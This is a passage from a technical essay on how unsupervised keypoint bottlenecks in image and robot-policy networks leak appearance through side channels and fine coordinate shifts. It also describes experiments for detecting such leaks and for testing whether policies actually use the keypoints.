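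A policy trained on actions benefits less from encoding appearance, because colour information lowers its error only if the right action depends on colour, for example when a robot has to sort red and green blocks.

### An image inside a line drawing

*Self-supervised Learning of Interpretable Keypoints from Unlabelled Videos* (Jakab, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the most direct demonstration of leakage. Its system, KeypointGAN, represents a pose as a picture of a skeleton, with lines between the joints. An encoder turns a photograph into a skeleton picture, and a decoder turns that picture back into a photograph. A third network learns to distinguish the encoder's pictures from skeletons drawn from real pose data, which pushes the encoder to produce realistic skeletons.

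The researchers examined a version in which the decoder receives only the skeleton picture, directly from the encoder. This version resembles CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of images without matched pairs. The reconstructed photographs looked reasonably good, even though a stick figure does not specify clothes, skin colour or the room. When the researchers plotted the logarithm of the skeleton picture, they found a faint, structured pattern in areas that had looked empty, where the encoder had learned to store the missing appearance.

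The logarithm helps because a screen with 256 grey levels shows values of 0.001 and 0.00001 as the same black, while their base-10 logarithms are −3 and −5. A network that computes with 32-bit numbers can distinguish the original values. After a softmax, a heatmap cell whose score is 7 below the peak has less than a thousandth of the peak's probability, so it also looks black in an ordinary plot. Anyone inspecting heatmaps that feed another network should also plot their logarithms.

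KeypointGAN prevents this by redrawing the encoder's picture. A separate network estimates the joints' coordinates from that picture, and a fixed formula draws a clean skeleton from the coordinates. The decoder receives only the clean skeleton and another frame of the same video, which supplies the appearance. Without that other frame, training with the redrawing step did not converge, which suggests that the clean skeleton no longer carried enough appearance information to rebuild the photograph.

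On a simplified version of Human3.6M, adding the redrawing step reduced the error in joint positions from 3.60% to 2.86% of the image size. Supplying the second frame without the redrawing step did not help, as the error was 3.60% with the frame and 3.54% without it. Jakab and colleagues say this is because the model could still leak appearance through the skeleton picture. That is plausible, but the comparison measures only joint errors. They showed the leak only in example images from the version without a second frame, where the incentive to leak is strongest.

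### What each step of the bottleneck removes

Jakab and colleagues (2018) consider whether the layer could be simplified by passing the heatmaps straight to the generator. They answer that the later steps, above all calculating the average position, ensure that very little of the target image survives. The table follows one keypoint through the layer.

| Stage | Independent values | What the stage removes |
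|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of scores | 256 | whatever the network cannot fit into a 16 by 16 grid |
| Softmax | 255 | the overall level of the scores |
| Average position | 2 | the height, width, shape and number of the peaks |
| Redrawn blob | 2 | nothing more |

The softmax turns arbitrary scores into probabilities but removes only one value. The logarithm of each probability is the original score minus a constant shared by every cell, so a network that receives the probabilities can recover the scores up to that constant. Almost all of the information loss happens later, when the layer takes the average.

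A raw heatmap of 16 by 16 cells, with 8 bits per cell, can hold up to 2,048 bits, while the position of a single cell takes only 8 bits because there are 256 cells. Ten raw heatmaps could hold 20,480 bits, or 1.25 bits per pixel of a 128 by 128 image, which is enough for ordinary photo compression to produce a recognisable picture.

These figures are limits on what a channel could carry at this precision, and a trained network may use far less. The 8 bits also assume that the position is a whole cell, but soft-argmax can place a dot between cells, so the coordinates have some spare capacity too.

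The experiment in which Jakab and colleagues replaced the keypoints with an unrestricted vector does not measure leakage, though it could easily be read that way. The landmark error was 20.60% for a vector of 10 numbers, 21.94% for 20 and 28.96% for 60, compared with 2.58% for 30 keypoints.

Thirty keypoints are also 60 numbers, so the two codes in the last comparison are the same size. The keypoints' advantage must come from the form of the code, which ties each pair of numbers to a place in the image. According to the paper, nothing encourages the vector to encode geometry explicitly. The vector may have contained more appearance, or the same geometry in a form that a linear map cannot decode. The landmark error doesn't show which is true, or how much appearance the 30 keypoints carried.

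### Strength as an extra number

Several later designs deliberately let some information other than keypoint position through the bottleneck again. A declared side channel is a separate output that the design lists, such as a confidence value, so an inspector can plot it next to the keypoint. An undeclared side channel is appearance information inside an output that is supposed to contain something else, like the pattern in the skeleton picture. An inspector knows where to look for a declared channel, but training still determines what its values mean.

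*Unsupervised Learning of Object Structure and Dynamics from Videos* (Minderer, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced the intensity value, a heatmap's mean, which the fall-detection system described earlier uses to identify missing keypoints. The layer multiplies each keypoint's redrawn blob by its intensity, so a keypoint with an intensity near zero almost disappears from the generator's input. The researchers intend the intensity to indicate whether an object is present. They recommend using more keypoints than objects and letting the intensities switch off the surplus.

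Training does not restrict the intensity to this meaning. If the layer normalises a heatmap by dividing it by its sum, doubling every value doubles the intensity without moving the dot, so the network can set the two independently. The generator receives the first frame of the video and has to produce the difference between that frame and the current one. Information about a change in lighting since the first frame can reach the generator only through the keypoints, and the intensities are a convenient way to encode it. The generator also receives the first frame's blobs and could compare their strength with that of the current blobs.

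The sparsity loss does not prevent heatmap intensities from encoding appearance, because it penalizes large intensities but not informative ones. An intensity that alternates between 0.10 and 0.12 incurs the same average penalty as a constant 0.11, yet it carries one bit per frame.

Minderer and colleagues did not test what the intensities encode besides presence. They moved keypoints by hand and found that shifting one near an arm moved the arm and left the rest of the picture unchanged. A similar experiment could keep the positions fixed and vary only the intensity. If intensity encodes only presence, the body part should fade in and out, whereas a change in shirt colour or room brightness would show that intensity also carries appearance.

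Some evidence suggests that intensity is an unreliable signal of whether an object is present. *Entropy-driven Unsupervised Keypoint Representation Learning in Videos* (2022), which proposes a competing method, applied the detector to a video in which a hand enters and leaves. More keypoints became active when the hand appeared, but the detector struggled when the hand disappeared. Hiding low-intensity dots may therefore still leave some dots for objects that are no longer in view.

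A policy can receive such a number too. Boney, Ilin and Kannala (2021), in *Learning of feature points without additional supervision improves RL from images*, trained an agent called FPAC on simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. FPAC learns its keypoints from the rewards, without rebuilding any images. Each keypoint has two coordinates and a scalar feature

$$m_k = \tanh\Big(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y} h(x,y,k)\Big)$$

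where h(x, y, k) is the score that heatmap k gives to a cell, and H and W are the height and width of the map. The tanh function compresses the result to between −1 and 1. The agent receives these values for 32 keypoints along with their changes since the previous frame, 192 numbers in all. A third of them come from the scalar features and do not appear in a picture of the dots.

Adding the same amount to every score changes $m_k$ but does not move the dot. The scalar feature also summarises the whole heatmap, not just the area around the dot, so a change in the floor's brightness could alter it even if the dot stays on the robot's foot.

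Unlike the formula, the code printed in the paper applies tanh to each cell before averaging, so a very strong response counts hardly more than a fairly strong one. If most scores are large in magnitude, the result is roughly the share of cells with positive scores minus the share with negative scores. That is closer to a measure of area than of strength, and it would grow as an object came nearer to the camera.

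Boney and colleagues compared agents with and without the scalar feature. It made a large difference in Ball in Cup Catch, where the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup, but little in the other tasks. They suggest that the feature can encode presence, but they do not test what it encoded in this task. Some heatmaps in Ball in Cup Catch respond to more than one object. The total response might fall when the cup hides part of the ball, which could help the agent recognise a catch. The task may also be unusually sensitive to the form of its inputs, since it was the only one in which switching from absolute to relative coordinates had a significant effect.

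The effect is weak elsewhere, perhaps because policies benefit less from encoding appearance. The objects in these simulated tasks keep the same colours throughout, so colour information is of little use to an agent. In a task that depends on colour, the same 32 numbers might encode it.

Heatmaps can contain useful information even when training does not reward the network for putting it there. In B-KinD, the image generator receives only blobs of fixed width, yet adding the heatmaps' peak values improved the classifiers of mouse behaviour, as described earlier. Sun and colleagues found no further improvement when they also added the heatmaps' shapes. The mean average precision was 0.852 with the shapes and 0.857 without them.

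The benefit of adding the peak values also depended on how the researchers had trained the keypoints. For keypoints learned by rebuilding images cropped to each mouse, adding the peak values did not improve precision (0.812 with them, 0.819 without). For keypoints from a detector trained on human labels, it raised precision from 0.856 to 0.874. These results show that some heatmaps contain information about behaviour beyond the keypoint positions. The researchers did not test whether the heatmaps also reveal a mouse's appearance.

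### Widths, ellipses and attached features

The width of a blob is another possible side channel. Awan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Landmark Discovery Using Consistency Guided Bottleneck*, modified the 2018 layer so that unreliable keypoints produce wider blobs. Their network summarises the image features at each keypoint in 256 numbers and groups these summaries across images into clusters. The keypoint's consistency d is its cosine similarity to the nearest cluster centre, which is at most 1, and the blob's width is

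$$\sigma_k = \frac{1}{\exp(d)}$$

before the method rescales it. A keypoint with d = 0.9 has a width of 0.41, and one with d = 0.5 has a width of 0.61.

The width thus depends on how the image looks around the keypoint. If sunglasses make the features at an eye unusual, the blob there becomes wider, and the generator could learn to associate a wide blob at the eye with sunglasses. A blob can also be wide for many other reasons, so its width would be an ambiguous signal.

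On the MAFL faces, the error was 3.99% with a fixed width, 4.21% with random widths and 3.50% with widths based on consistency. The result with random widths shows that varying the width does not help by itself. Awan and colleagues argue that consistency-based widths helped because the generator relied less on noisy keypoints, but the generator may also have learned something about the target's appearance from the widths. The method also rebuilt images of cats more accurately, which fits both explanations. The researchers did not test whether the widths leaked information about appearance.

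The fixed-width result comes from the paper's own implementation. Jakab and colleagues had reported an error of 3.19% with 10 fixed-width keypoints, which is lower than the new method's error, so the advantage of varying the width is less certain than the comparison suggests.

*Animating Arbitrary Objects via Deep Motion Transfer* (2018) describes a layer that fits an ellipse-shaped Gaussian to each heatmap. Besides the two coordinates, the network estimates a covariance matrix, which adds three numbers for the horizontal spread, vertical spread and tilt. These can usefully pass on more geometry. If a heatmap stretches along a forearm, the ellipse gives the arm's direction, which a single dot cannot. But the same three numbers could also vary with blur or clothing. An inspector should at least draw the ellipses, because drawing only the centres leaves out three of the five numbers for each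 keypoint.

Zhang and colleagues give the decoder appearance information explicitly. Their decoder has no second image to copy appearance from, so keypoint positions alone would be enough only for very simple pictures, such as handwritten digits. They therefore attach a descriptor, a short list of feature values, to each keypoint and another to the background. A separate network computes a grid of image features. The method averages these features under a soft mask around each keypoint and reduces the result to fewer values.

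The decoder cannot reproduce the picture if the descriptor is too small, but a descriptor that is too large can describe the whole image, and training then does little to push the keypoints towards meaningful positions. The mask does not fully prevent this, because the features under it also reflect the wider surroundings, so a descriptor attached to the nose may include information about the hair.

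The game-playing agents of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also received appearance information by design, because their input included the image features around each keypoint. In such a system, the dot marking a keypoint shows where its features come from.

### Testing for a leak

One test for hidden appearance information is to give the generator a source and a target with different appearances. Jakab and colleagues trained on pairs that matched in style, such as two digits from the same house number, and then combined unrelated images. In one example, the generator redrew a 3 in the colours of an image of a 5. With people, it kept the background, hat and shoes from the source image and took the pose from the target. If the target's keypoints had strongly influenced the colours, some of the target's colours should have appeared in the result.

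The swaps are good evidence that the generator takes most of the visible appearance from the source. But they are example images, and the researchers did not measure how often traces of the target's appearance remained. A generator might also ignore leaked colour because colour is easier to get from the source image. Another network that received the same code without a source image could still use the leaked information.

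*Unsupervised Landmark Learning from Unpaired Data* (2020) reports a check in which the decoder received only the pose features. The faces it produced kept the pose of each input but all had the same standard appearance. Differences in skin or hair colour between these faces would have revealed a leak. However, the pose features could still contain appearance information that this decoder doesn't use. Training a new decoder to rebuild the target from the pose features alone would be a stricter test.

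A researcher can quantify a leak with a probe, a small classifier trained on the output of the frozen keypoint network. The probe might predict hair colour, first from the coordinates alone and then from the coordinates and the side channel together. The first result serves as a baseline because the coordinates can carry appearance too. Any improvement in the second result on new images comes from the side channel. Sun and colleagues made this kind of comparison between positions alone and positions with peak values, but their classifiers predicted behaviour instead of appearance.

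A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because it may be unable to decode the pattern. In KeypointGAN's skeleton picture, for example, the lines are far brighter than the hidden pattern, so a simple probe on the raw pixels could miss the pattern even though the decoder can rebuild a photograph from it. The researcher should therefore also train a probe on the logarithm of the values, and include a probe about as large as the network that normally receives the values.

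## Appearance carried by the coordinates themselves

A bottleneck that passes only coordinates has none of the side channels that come with heatmap strengths, blob widths or attached features. Appearance can still get through, because it can influence where a keypoint lies. There are three ways this can happen:

- Real shape goes with identity. Keypoints on both sides of a jaw give its width, which is true information about position and also a clue to whose face it is.
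- The detector's choice of place depends on appearance. A keypoint might mark the corner of the eye on a bare face, but the edge of the frame on a face with glasses.
- Fine displacements act as a code. A keypoint might lie a tenth of a pixel further right whenever the person wears a red shirt, and the next network could learn to turn this shift back into red.

Someone inspecting the keypoints can see the width of a jaw and might notice a keypoint jumping to the glasses, but would not notice one shifting by a tenth of a pixel.

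### How much the coordinates can hold

Thirty keypoints, each in one of the 256 cells of a 16 by 16 grid, can carry at most 30 × 8 = 240 bits. If the next network can also distinguish four positions within a cell in each direction, each keypoint can carry 4 more bits, and the total rises to 360. If the 60 coordinates are stored as 32-bit numbers, they can carry at most 60 × 32 = 1,920 bits.

A small part of this would be enough for a serious leak. With 18 bits, a network could give each of the roughly 200,000 celebrity photographs mentioned earlier its own number, and 24 bits specify a screen colour exactly. But the coordinates must also describe the pose, and in cropped face pictures each keypoint moves only a little. If every keypoint stays within a 3-by-3 block of cells, the whole-cell positions carry about 95 bits in total.

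Zhang and colleagues trained one model on all ten handwritten digits without attaching descriptors to the keypoints. The decoder redrew images of 28 by 28 pixels from 7 keypoints, or 14 numbers, so it used the coordinates to determine which digit to draw as well as where to draw it. This is not a leak, since a digit is little more than its shape.

### Real shape that reveals identity

The same researchers used the coordinates of 30 face keypoints to train a linear classifier for each of 13 attributes that they considered related to shape. For comparison, they trained classifiers on features from FaceNet, a network built to recognise people. The table gives the accuracy in % for some of the attributes and the average over all 13.

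| Attribute | Keypoints (60 numbers) | FaceNet, top layer (128 numbers) | FaceNet, convolutional layer (1,792 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 88.8 | 76.2 | 81.5 |
| High cheekbones | 82.5 | 72.6 | 77.3 |
| Mouth slightly open | 81.3 | 74.4 | 80.9 |
| Male | 88.4 | 82.7 | 90.0 |
| Double chin | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Receding hairline | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| Average of all 13 | 83.2 | 80.0 | 82.4 |

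The averages overstate how well the keypoints describe a person. About 70% of the keypoints' lead over FaceNet's top layer comes from the first three attributes in the table, which change with facial expression. A network that recognises people should ignore expression, so FaceNet's poor results on these attributes are expected. Some of the high figures may also mean little, because the paper gives no baseline for a classifier that always chooses the more common answer. The nearly identical results for double chins suggest that such a classifier would score about 94.5% there.

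The result for "Male" is more informative, because the keypoints beat FaceNet's top layer by almost six percentage points. It has two reasonable interpretations. The first is that the keypoints mark features such as the jaw and eyebrows correctly, and so capture the average difference in shape between men's and women's faces. Zhang and colleagues present the test as evidence that their keypoints describe faces well.

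Second, the next network receives more than location information. Whatever the cause, it can tell men from women with 88.4% accuracy from coordinates that a reader might take to describe only the pose. A bottleneck meant to keep such information out of a decision has failed, even if every keypoint is in the right place.

The test does not measure how much of the 88.4% comes from real shape. Make-up or hair could shift the keypoints slightly, and the classifier would use those shifts too. One check would be to train the same classifier on 30 hand-placed points. If the learned keypoints did clearly better, that would suggest they carry something besides the shape of the face. Predicting attributes with no obvious link to shape, such as hair colour, would also be a better test.

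The effect of real shape is visible in face reenactment, which animates a photograph of one person, the source, with the movements of another, the driver. *FACEGAN* (2020) illustrates that when the driver's landmarks control the picture directly, the output takes on the outline of the driver's face instead of the source's, because the landmarks include that outline. *Single Source One Shot Reenactment using Weighted motion From Paired Feature Points* (2021) reports the same problem for FOM, a well-known method that learns its keypoints without labels.

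Transferring only the movement reduces this leak. Let $s_k$ be keypoint k in the source photograph and $d_k(t)$ the same keypoint on the driver in frame t. The system then places the keypoint at

$$q_k(t) = s_k + d_k(t) - d_k(0)$$

A broader jaw shifts $d_k(t)$ and $d_k(0)$ by about the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the shift. This works only if the driver starts in roughly the same pose as the source. The difference would also be of little use to a robot's policy, which needs the object's position and not just how far it has moved.

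### Appearance that moves the dot

The pull towards the centre, derived earlier, lets appearance change a coordinate even when the shape stays the same. Lower contrast usually lowers the peak score, which strengthens the pull. Suppose a 10% drop in contrast lowers the score by 10%. On the 16 by 16 map with the object in column 15, lowering the score from 10 to 9 moves the dot by 0.12 columns, or about 2 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide. Lowering it from 7 to 6.3 moves the dot by 0.85 columns, or about 14 pixels.

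The next network could not separate contrast from position using a single coordinate, but it could using two keypoints on the same rigid object. If both keypoints have the same score, the pull also brings them closer together. Keypoints that should be four columns apart are 3.2 columns apart at a score of 7 and 2.7 at a score of 6.3. A network that has learned the object's size could estimate its contrast from this distance, although moving the object further from the camera would also bring the keypoints closer together.

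For a robot, the displacement is probably more harmful than the appearance information it carries. A policy trained with a dark cup could reach several pixels to one side of a pale cup.

The place a keypoint marks can also change abruptly. Ryou and Perona found that their model no longer predicted consistent keypoints in photographs of animals when appearance varied too much. If a keypoint lands on the shoulder of one animal and the neck of another because their coats differ, its position carries information about the coat.

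*LatentKeypointGAN* (2021) generates images from keypoints and separate appearance values. To check for this problem, the paper tests whether the keypoints stay on the same parts when colour or texture changes. It trains a detector on 200,000 generated images and measures how well the detector's keypoints predict annotated facial landmarks. That score combines the influence of colour with every other source of error. A more direct test would be to recolour one photograph many times and measure how far each keypoint moves, since none should move at all.

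### Fine displacements as a code

The best evidence that training can produce a hidden code comes from image translation. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn the maps back into photographs, using about 1,000 images of each kind. One part of the loss required the second network to recover the original photograph. Recovering it in detail should be impossible, because many different photographs match the same map.

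The recovered photographs contained details that were missing from the visible map. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the map showed plain grey there. When the researchers amplified the map's local contrast, they found a fine pattern in areas that had looked empty.

They then added random noise to the maps. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the recovered photographs almost as much as stronger noise did, and ordinary JPEG compression made recovery fail. Noise that varied smoothly across the map had little effect. So most of the information lay in a faint, fine-grained signal rather than in the visible roads and buildings.

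The two networks had learned the code jointly. Chu and colleagues could make the second network produce any photograph they chose by imperceptibly altering an unrelated map. The alteration needed shrank during training, which indicates that the second network was learning to amplify tiny differences.

Keypoint models that reconstruct images train an encoder and a decoder together, so small shifts in the coordinates could in principle carry appearance information. For example, suppose the layer redraws each keypoint as a blob with a width σ of one cell. Moving the blob by 0.02 cells changes the brightness on its steepest side by about 0.012, or 3 levels out of 256. This shift is 0.16 pixels in a 128 by 128 pixel image with a 16 by 16 grid.

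A keypoint model would have to learn a different kind of code, though, because the networks of Chu and colleagues were insensitive to smooth changes, and shifting a keypoint changes its blob smoothly. It would also have much less room to hide a signal. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, while 30 keypoints have 60, which might be enough to encode the colour of a shirt but not the texture of a roof.

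No published experiment appears to have demonstrated such a code in the coordinates of a keypoint model. Jakab and colleagues found their hidden pattern in a skeleton picture, using a simplified version of their system that lacked both the second video frame and the step that reduces the picture to coordinates. They say that the coordinate step "significantly limits" leakage, but not that it prevents it.

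KeypointGAN, their full system, also trains the network that reads coordinates from the skeleton picture beforehand, on separate pose data, rather than together with the decoder. Its training therefore does not reward sensitivity to faint patterns, as the receiver's did in the map experiment. The decoder also receives a second video frame, which removes most of the incentive to send appearance through the coordinates. With both the second frame and the redrawing step, the landmark error on faces fell from 11.89% to 9.64% of the distance between the eyes. This shows that the bottleneck helps to locate landmarks, but it does not measure what appearance information remains in the coordinates.

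The usual training losses for keypoints do little to stop the coordinates from carrying appearance information. Zhang and colleagues write that, before they add their constraints, nothing prevents the coordinates from becoming arbitrary latent values. An equivariance loss penalises a displacement that fails to follow a warp, but the penalty can be small compared with the gain in reconstruction. With the weights printed for their 30-keypoint face model, a keypoint one pixel off adds about 1.6 to the loss. Late in training, the reconstruction loss falls by the same amount when the error of a single colour value falls from 0.10 to 0.098.

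If the code averages over the picture instead of summing, all 19,200 colour values would have to improve by that much. One bit about overall brightness could achieve this. In this model, the attached descriptors can carry such information more easily, so training may put little pressure on the coordinates to carry it.

### An audit of another narrow bottleneck

*Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (Vimalkanth and Mitra, 2026) shows that the width of a bottleneck is a poor guide to how much it leaks. The study examined networks that estimate where a person is looking from simulated lensless-camera images. After training the networks on other people, Vimalkanth and Mitra tried to identify 36 people from various internal values and outputs. A classifier learned from 75 labelled frames of each person and was tested on another 25. Random guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

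One gaze network, which was not trained to recognise people, compressed the image to 8 numbers. A classifier still identified the right person from these numbers in 78.6% of frames, and in 75.4% and 78.5% when the network was retrained with other random seeds. With a bottleneck of the same width on a different, frozen image network, identification accuracy was 91.8%, although gaze estimates were much worse. The two bottlenecks revealed different amounts about identity because the networks had learned to put different information in them.

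Even the final gaze direction, just three numbers, was enough to identify people in 72.6% of frames, compared with 76.4% for the *true* gaze direction. Most of this leak must therefore come from where people really looked rather than from a hidden code, much as a correctly placed keypoint reveals the width of a jaw.

These networks had no keypoints, so the percentages do not apply to keypoint models. They also overstate how well the numbers describe a person. Each person's frames seem to have been recorded under similar conditions, and six simple measurements of the eye's position in the crop and the brightness of the image were enough for 95.5%, so the classifier may have relied on the recording conditions as much as on the eye itself. A keypoint model could pick up the same kind of information from the way each video is cropped.

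### Coordinate noise

Random noise on the coordinates can drown out a fine code. Suppose that the hidden displacements have a standard deviation of S and the noise has a standard deviation of n. For Gaussian noise, a coordinate can then carry at most

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{S^2}{n^2}\right)$$

bits of hidden information. With displacements of 0.05 cells and noise of 0.5 cells, this is 0.007 bits per coordinate, or 0.4 bits for all 60. To send 30 bits, the network would need displacements of about half a cell. In a 128-pixel image this is 4 pixels, which an inspector has a chance of seeing.

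The protection is weaker for video. If the code stays the same for 100 frames and the noise is independent in each frame, averaging over the frames reduces the noise tenfold, and the displacements of 0.05 cells can then carry 30 bits.

In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) tested whether training with noise reduces the information hidden in translated images. To measure this information, they replaced each colour in a generated map with the nearest colour used in real maps. This removes faint patterns, so a large increase in reconstruction error means the network had relied on them. On aerial photographs, the error increased by 21.8 with the ordinary method and by 12.3 after training with noise. On video game scenes, the increase fell from 27.4 to 9.2, but the researchers had also changed the loss weights there. The maps became slightly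 more accurate in both cases.

Noise reduced the hidden code considerably without removing it. For keypoints, noise also blurs the real position. Half a cell of noise, or 4 pixels, may be harmless when redrawing a face but could make a robot miss a peg. Adding the noise only during training avoids some of this blurring, though the networks may then learn a code that is robust to the noise.

### Rounding

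Rounding each keypoint to the nearest cell limits it to 8 bits and removes any code that depends on fractions of a cell. This has little effect on real shape, but a keypoint near the border between two cells could still carry one bit by moving from one to the other.

In the gaze study, rounding the output to a grid of 128 directions lowered identification from 72.6% to 38.1%, while the mean gaze error rose only from 7.14 to 7.43 degrees. The error rose so little because the estimates were already imprecise. On the 3 by 3 feature maps of some robot policies, each cell covers 28 pixels, so rounding to whole cells would make the keypoints almost useless. The grid has to be finer than the precision the task needs, so the coordinates can still carry some hidden information.

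Rounding the coordinates, like picking the highest-scoring cell, gives gradient descent no signal. Researchers can avoid this problem by rounding only after training, as a test. If the generator then draws the same person in slightly shifted positions, only precision was lost, but if the shirt changes colour, the fractional parts of the coordinates encoded appearance.

Both noise and rounding remove fine detail whether or not it is real. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) describes the same problem with a filter that removes fine patterns from generated images of cell nuclei. The filter removes the hidden signal, but also real structures such as small bright spots inside the nuclei.

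### Changing the appearance between paired images

A more targeted remedy is to recolour the images during training, but this can also encourage leakage. If the source and target have different random colours and the generator has to reproduce the target's, it cannot copy them from the source and can get them only from the keypoints.

The keypoint network should instead receive a randomly recoloured copy of the target, while the generator has to reproduce the original. Information about the original colours is then at least partly missing from the keypoint network's input, so no code can send it on. A loss term can also require the keypoints to stay in place when a function a recolours the image x:

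$$L_{\text{app}} = \sum_{k} \lVert p_k(a(\mathbf{x})) - p_k(\mathbf{x}) \rVert^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the position of keypoint k. This term directly counters the contrast effect by penalizing keypoints that move when the contrast changes. Zhang and colleagues varied brightness and contrast at random during training but did not measure whether this made their keypoints more stable.

Recolouring protects only against the changes it imitates. A network trained with random brightness might still respond to glasses or a patterned shirt, and recolouring doesn't change the shape of the face. Recolouring can also remove information that the detector needs. If a robot has to pick up the red block and leave the green one, a detector that ignores colour can't distinguish them.

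## Testing whether the policy uses what the keypoints show

The fifth assumption is that the policy relies on the dots in the picture. The reasoning behind it usually goes like this:

1. The dots are on the object.
2. The policy receives only the dots.
3. Therefore, the policy acts on the object's position.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because a network can receive a number and multiply it by a weight near zero. The argument also needs the premise that the actions change in the right way when the object's keypoints move. A picture of the keypoints can't establish this because it doesn't show the actions.

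### How well-placed dots can mislead

Suppose a robot learns to put cups on a tray that stood in the same place in every demonstration. A keypoint may follow the tray perfectly, but the policy can fit the demonstrations without using it, because a fixed destination predicts the actions equally well. If someone moves the tray, the keypoint moves with it, but the robot still puts the cup down where the tray used to be.

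A policy may also use only some of its keypoints at any one time. Singh, Torshizi and colleagues (2025), in *AFFORD2ACT*, trained policies that receive nothing but 19 tracked points, up to 15 on the object and 4 on the robot's hand. A gating layer gives each point a weight $w_k$, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers calculate an effective number of keypoints:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

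Equal weights would give an effective number of 19, while weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 give 2.8. The effective number was well below 19 on all six tasks, and the high weights moved between points as the task progressed. In the cutting task, for instance, they moved from the tip of the blade to the handle. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones reduced success from 92% to 52%.

The weights only roughly measure how much the policy uses each point. A transformer mixes information between the points before the gate, so a point with a low weight can still affect the action through the other points. If the researchers made the weights equal in a trained policy without retraining it, part of the drop in performance could come from giving the later layers a mixture they weren't trained on.

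The second premise is often false. Visuomotor policies conventionally receive the robot's own state as well as camera images, as *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) notes. If the object hardly moves between demonstrations, the joint angles may be enough to predict the next action. *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies* warns that policies may "shortcut through robot state" on such tasks. Similarly, a policy with a second camera on the wrist could locate the object in that camera's image while the inspector studies the keypoints from the other camera.

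In an extreme case, the images hardly affect the policy's actions. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of vision-language-action models, large robot policies that take images and a written instruction. The models' actions followed a similar trend even when researchers masked the images completely.

A policy may also use a relation between keypoints that can't be seen from any one of them. To pick up a pen, for example, the hand has to turn to match the pen's angle. If there is a keypoint at each end of the pen, the angle depends on the differences between their coordinates, so shifting both keypoints by the same amount should move the hand without turning it. Running only that test would miss the policy's use of the angle.

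The order of the points matters more for some tasks than for others. In the shuffling test by Chen and colleagues, the diffusion policy's success rate fell from 97% to 77% at picking up a cube, but from 96% to 2% at moving a can. Because the researchers also shuffled the points during training, the test shows what a policy can do with an unordered set of positions, not how the ordinary policy combines its points.

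### Moving a keypoint and watching the action

The most direct test is to change the coordinates after the bottleneck and leave everything else alone. Let z be the list of coordinates, q the policy's other inputs and π the layers that turn them into an action. If the inspector adds a displacement d to every keypoint in a group G, the action changes by

$$\Delta a_G = \pi(z + d_G,\, q) - \pi(z,\, q)$$

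where $d_G$ is d for the points in the group and zero for the rest. Suppose the action is a target position for the hand. If the inspector moves all the object's points by the equivalent of 2 cm on the table, a policy that relies entirely on them should move the target by 2 cm. The ratio of the two distances, called the gain below, is then 1. A policy that ignores the points has a gain of 0.

With a diffusion policy, the inspector has to use the same starting noise for both actions or average over many samples. If the policy receives several past frames, the inspector has to move the point in all of them, or it will appear to jump. The inspector should repeat the test in each phase of the task, since a point with no effect during the approach may matter during the grasp.

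Freezing a keypoint, which means holding its coordinates constant while the robot continues, tests whether the policy needs the updates. This test is less useful for an object that stands still. A cup's keypoints barely change until the hand reaches it, so freezing them has little effect before the grasp, even if the policy relies on them heavily. Substituting coordinates from another episode is more informative. If the policy uses them, the hand should reach for where the cup stood in that episode.

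The main weakness of all these tests is that the altered points may form a configuration that never occurred in training. Moving one of six points on a rigid cup distorts its shape, and the network's response may have little to do with its normal behaviour. Zhang, Xu and colleagues face the same problem with image regions and propose replacing a region's features with their average over the training data, which is less unnatural than setting them to zero. But a keypoint's average position can also be one that never occurred in training. If the cup always stood on either the left or the right shelf, its average position is in the empty space between them.

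Moving all the points on an object together is safer if the new position is within the range covered in training. The inspector can check the result by moving the real object. But this test can't show how much the policy relies on each point.

For individual points, it may help to remove many random combinations. Zhang, Xu and colleagues do this with image regions. They blur a random selection, measure the squared change in the predicted action, and assign that change to every region they blurred. After N such selections, the score of region i is

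$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{n=1}^{N} (1 - m_{n,i})\, \lVert a_n - a \rVert^2$$

where a is the original action, $a_n$ is the action under selection n, $m_{n,i}$ is 1 if region i stayed visible and 0 if not, and p is the probability of staying visible. The same calculation would work with keypoints in place of regions. It often removes several points at once, so it can also detect the importance of duplicates that would mask each other in single removals.

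Zhang, Xu and colleagues then calculate what share of the highest-scoring regions lies on things irrelevant to the task, such as walls, reflections and distractors. They report that this share predicts how well a policy generalises to new environments. They count the table as relevant because it supports the objects, so the measure would not flag a policy that relied on the table's texture.

### Removing keypoints

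Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning*, removed keypoints from a policy that controls a surgical robot. The robot had to place a peg on a vertical stick. The policy receives the positions of five points on the instrument, along with the joint angles, the joint velocities and its last action. An operator marks the points in the first frame and software tracks them, so they are not learned keypoints.

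| Condition | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| All five points | 9 |
| Random noise on the points (standard deviation of 5 pixels) | 8 |
| Two random points masked | 3 |
| Four random points masked | 0 |
| New policy trained and run without keypoints | 0 |

The difference between 9 and 8 is too small to interpret. If masking two points had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 9 and 3 would occur only about 2% of the time. However, the training, as described, adds noise to the points but doesn't mask any, so the policy may have failed partly because missing points were unfamiliar.

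Retraining avoids this problem. The policy trained without keypoints could adapt to their absence and still failed each time, which is good evidence that the task needed the keypoints as a group. Because Yan and colleagues masked points at random, the results do not show which ones mattered most. Retraining also shows only whether a policy can learn the task without the points. Even if one can, the original policy might still use them.

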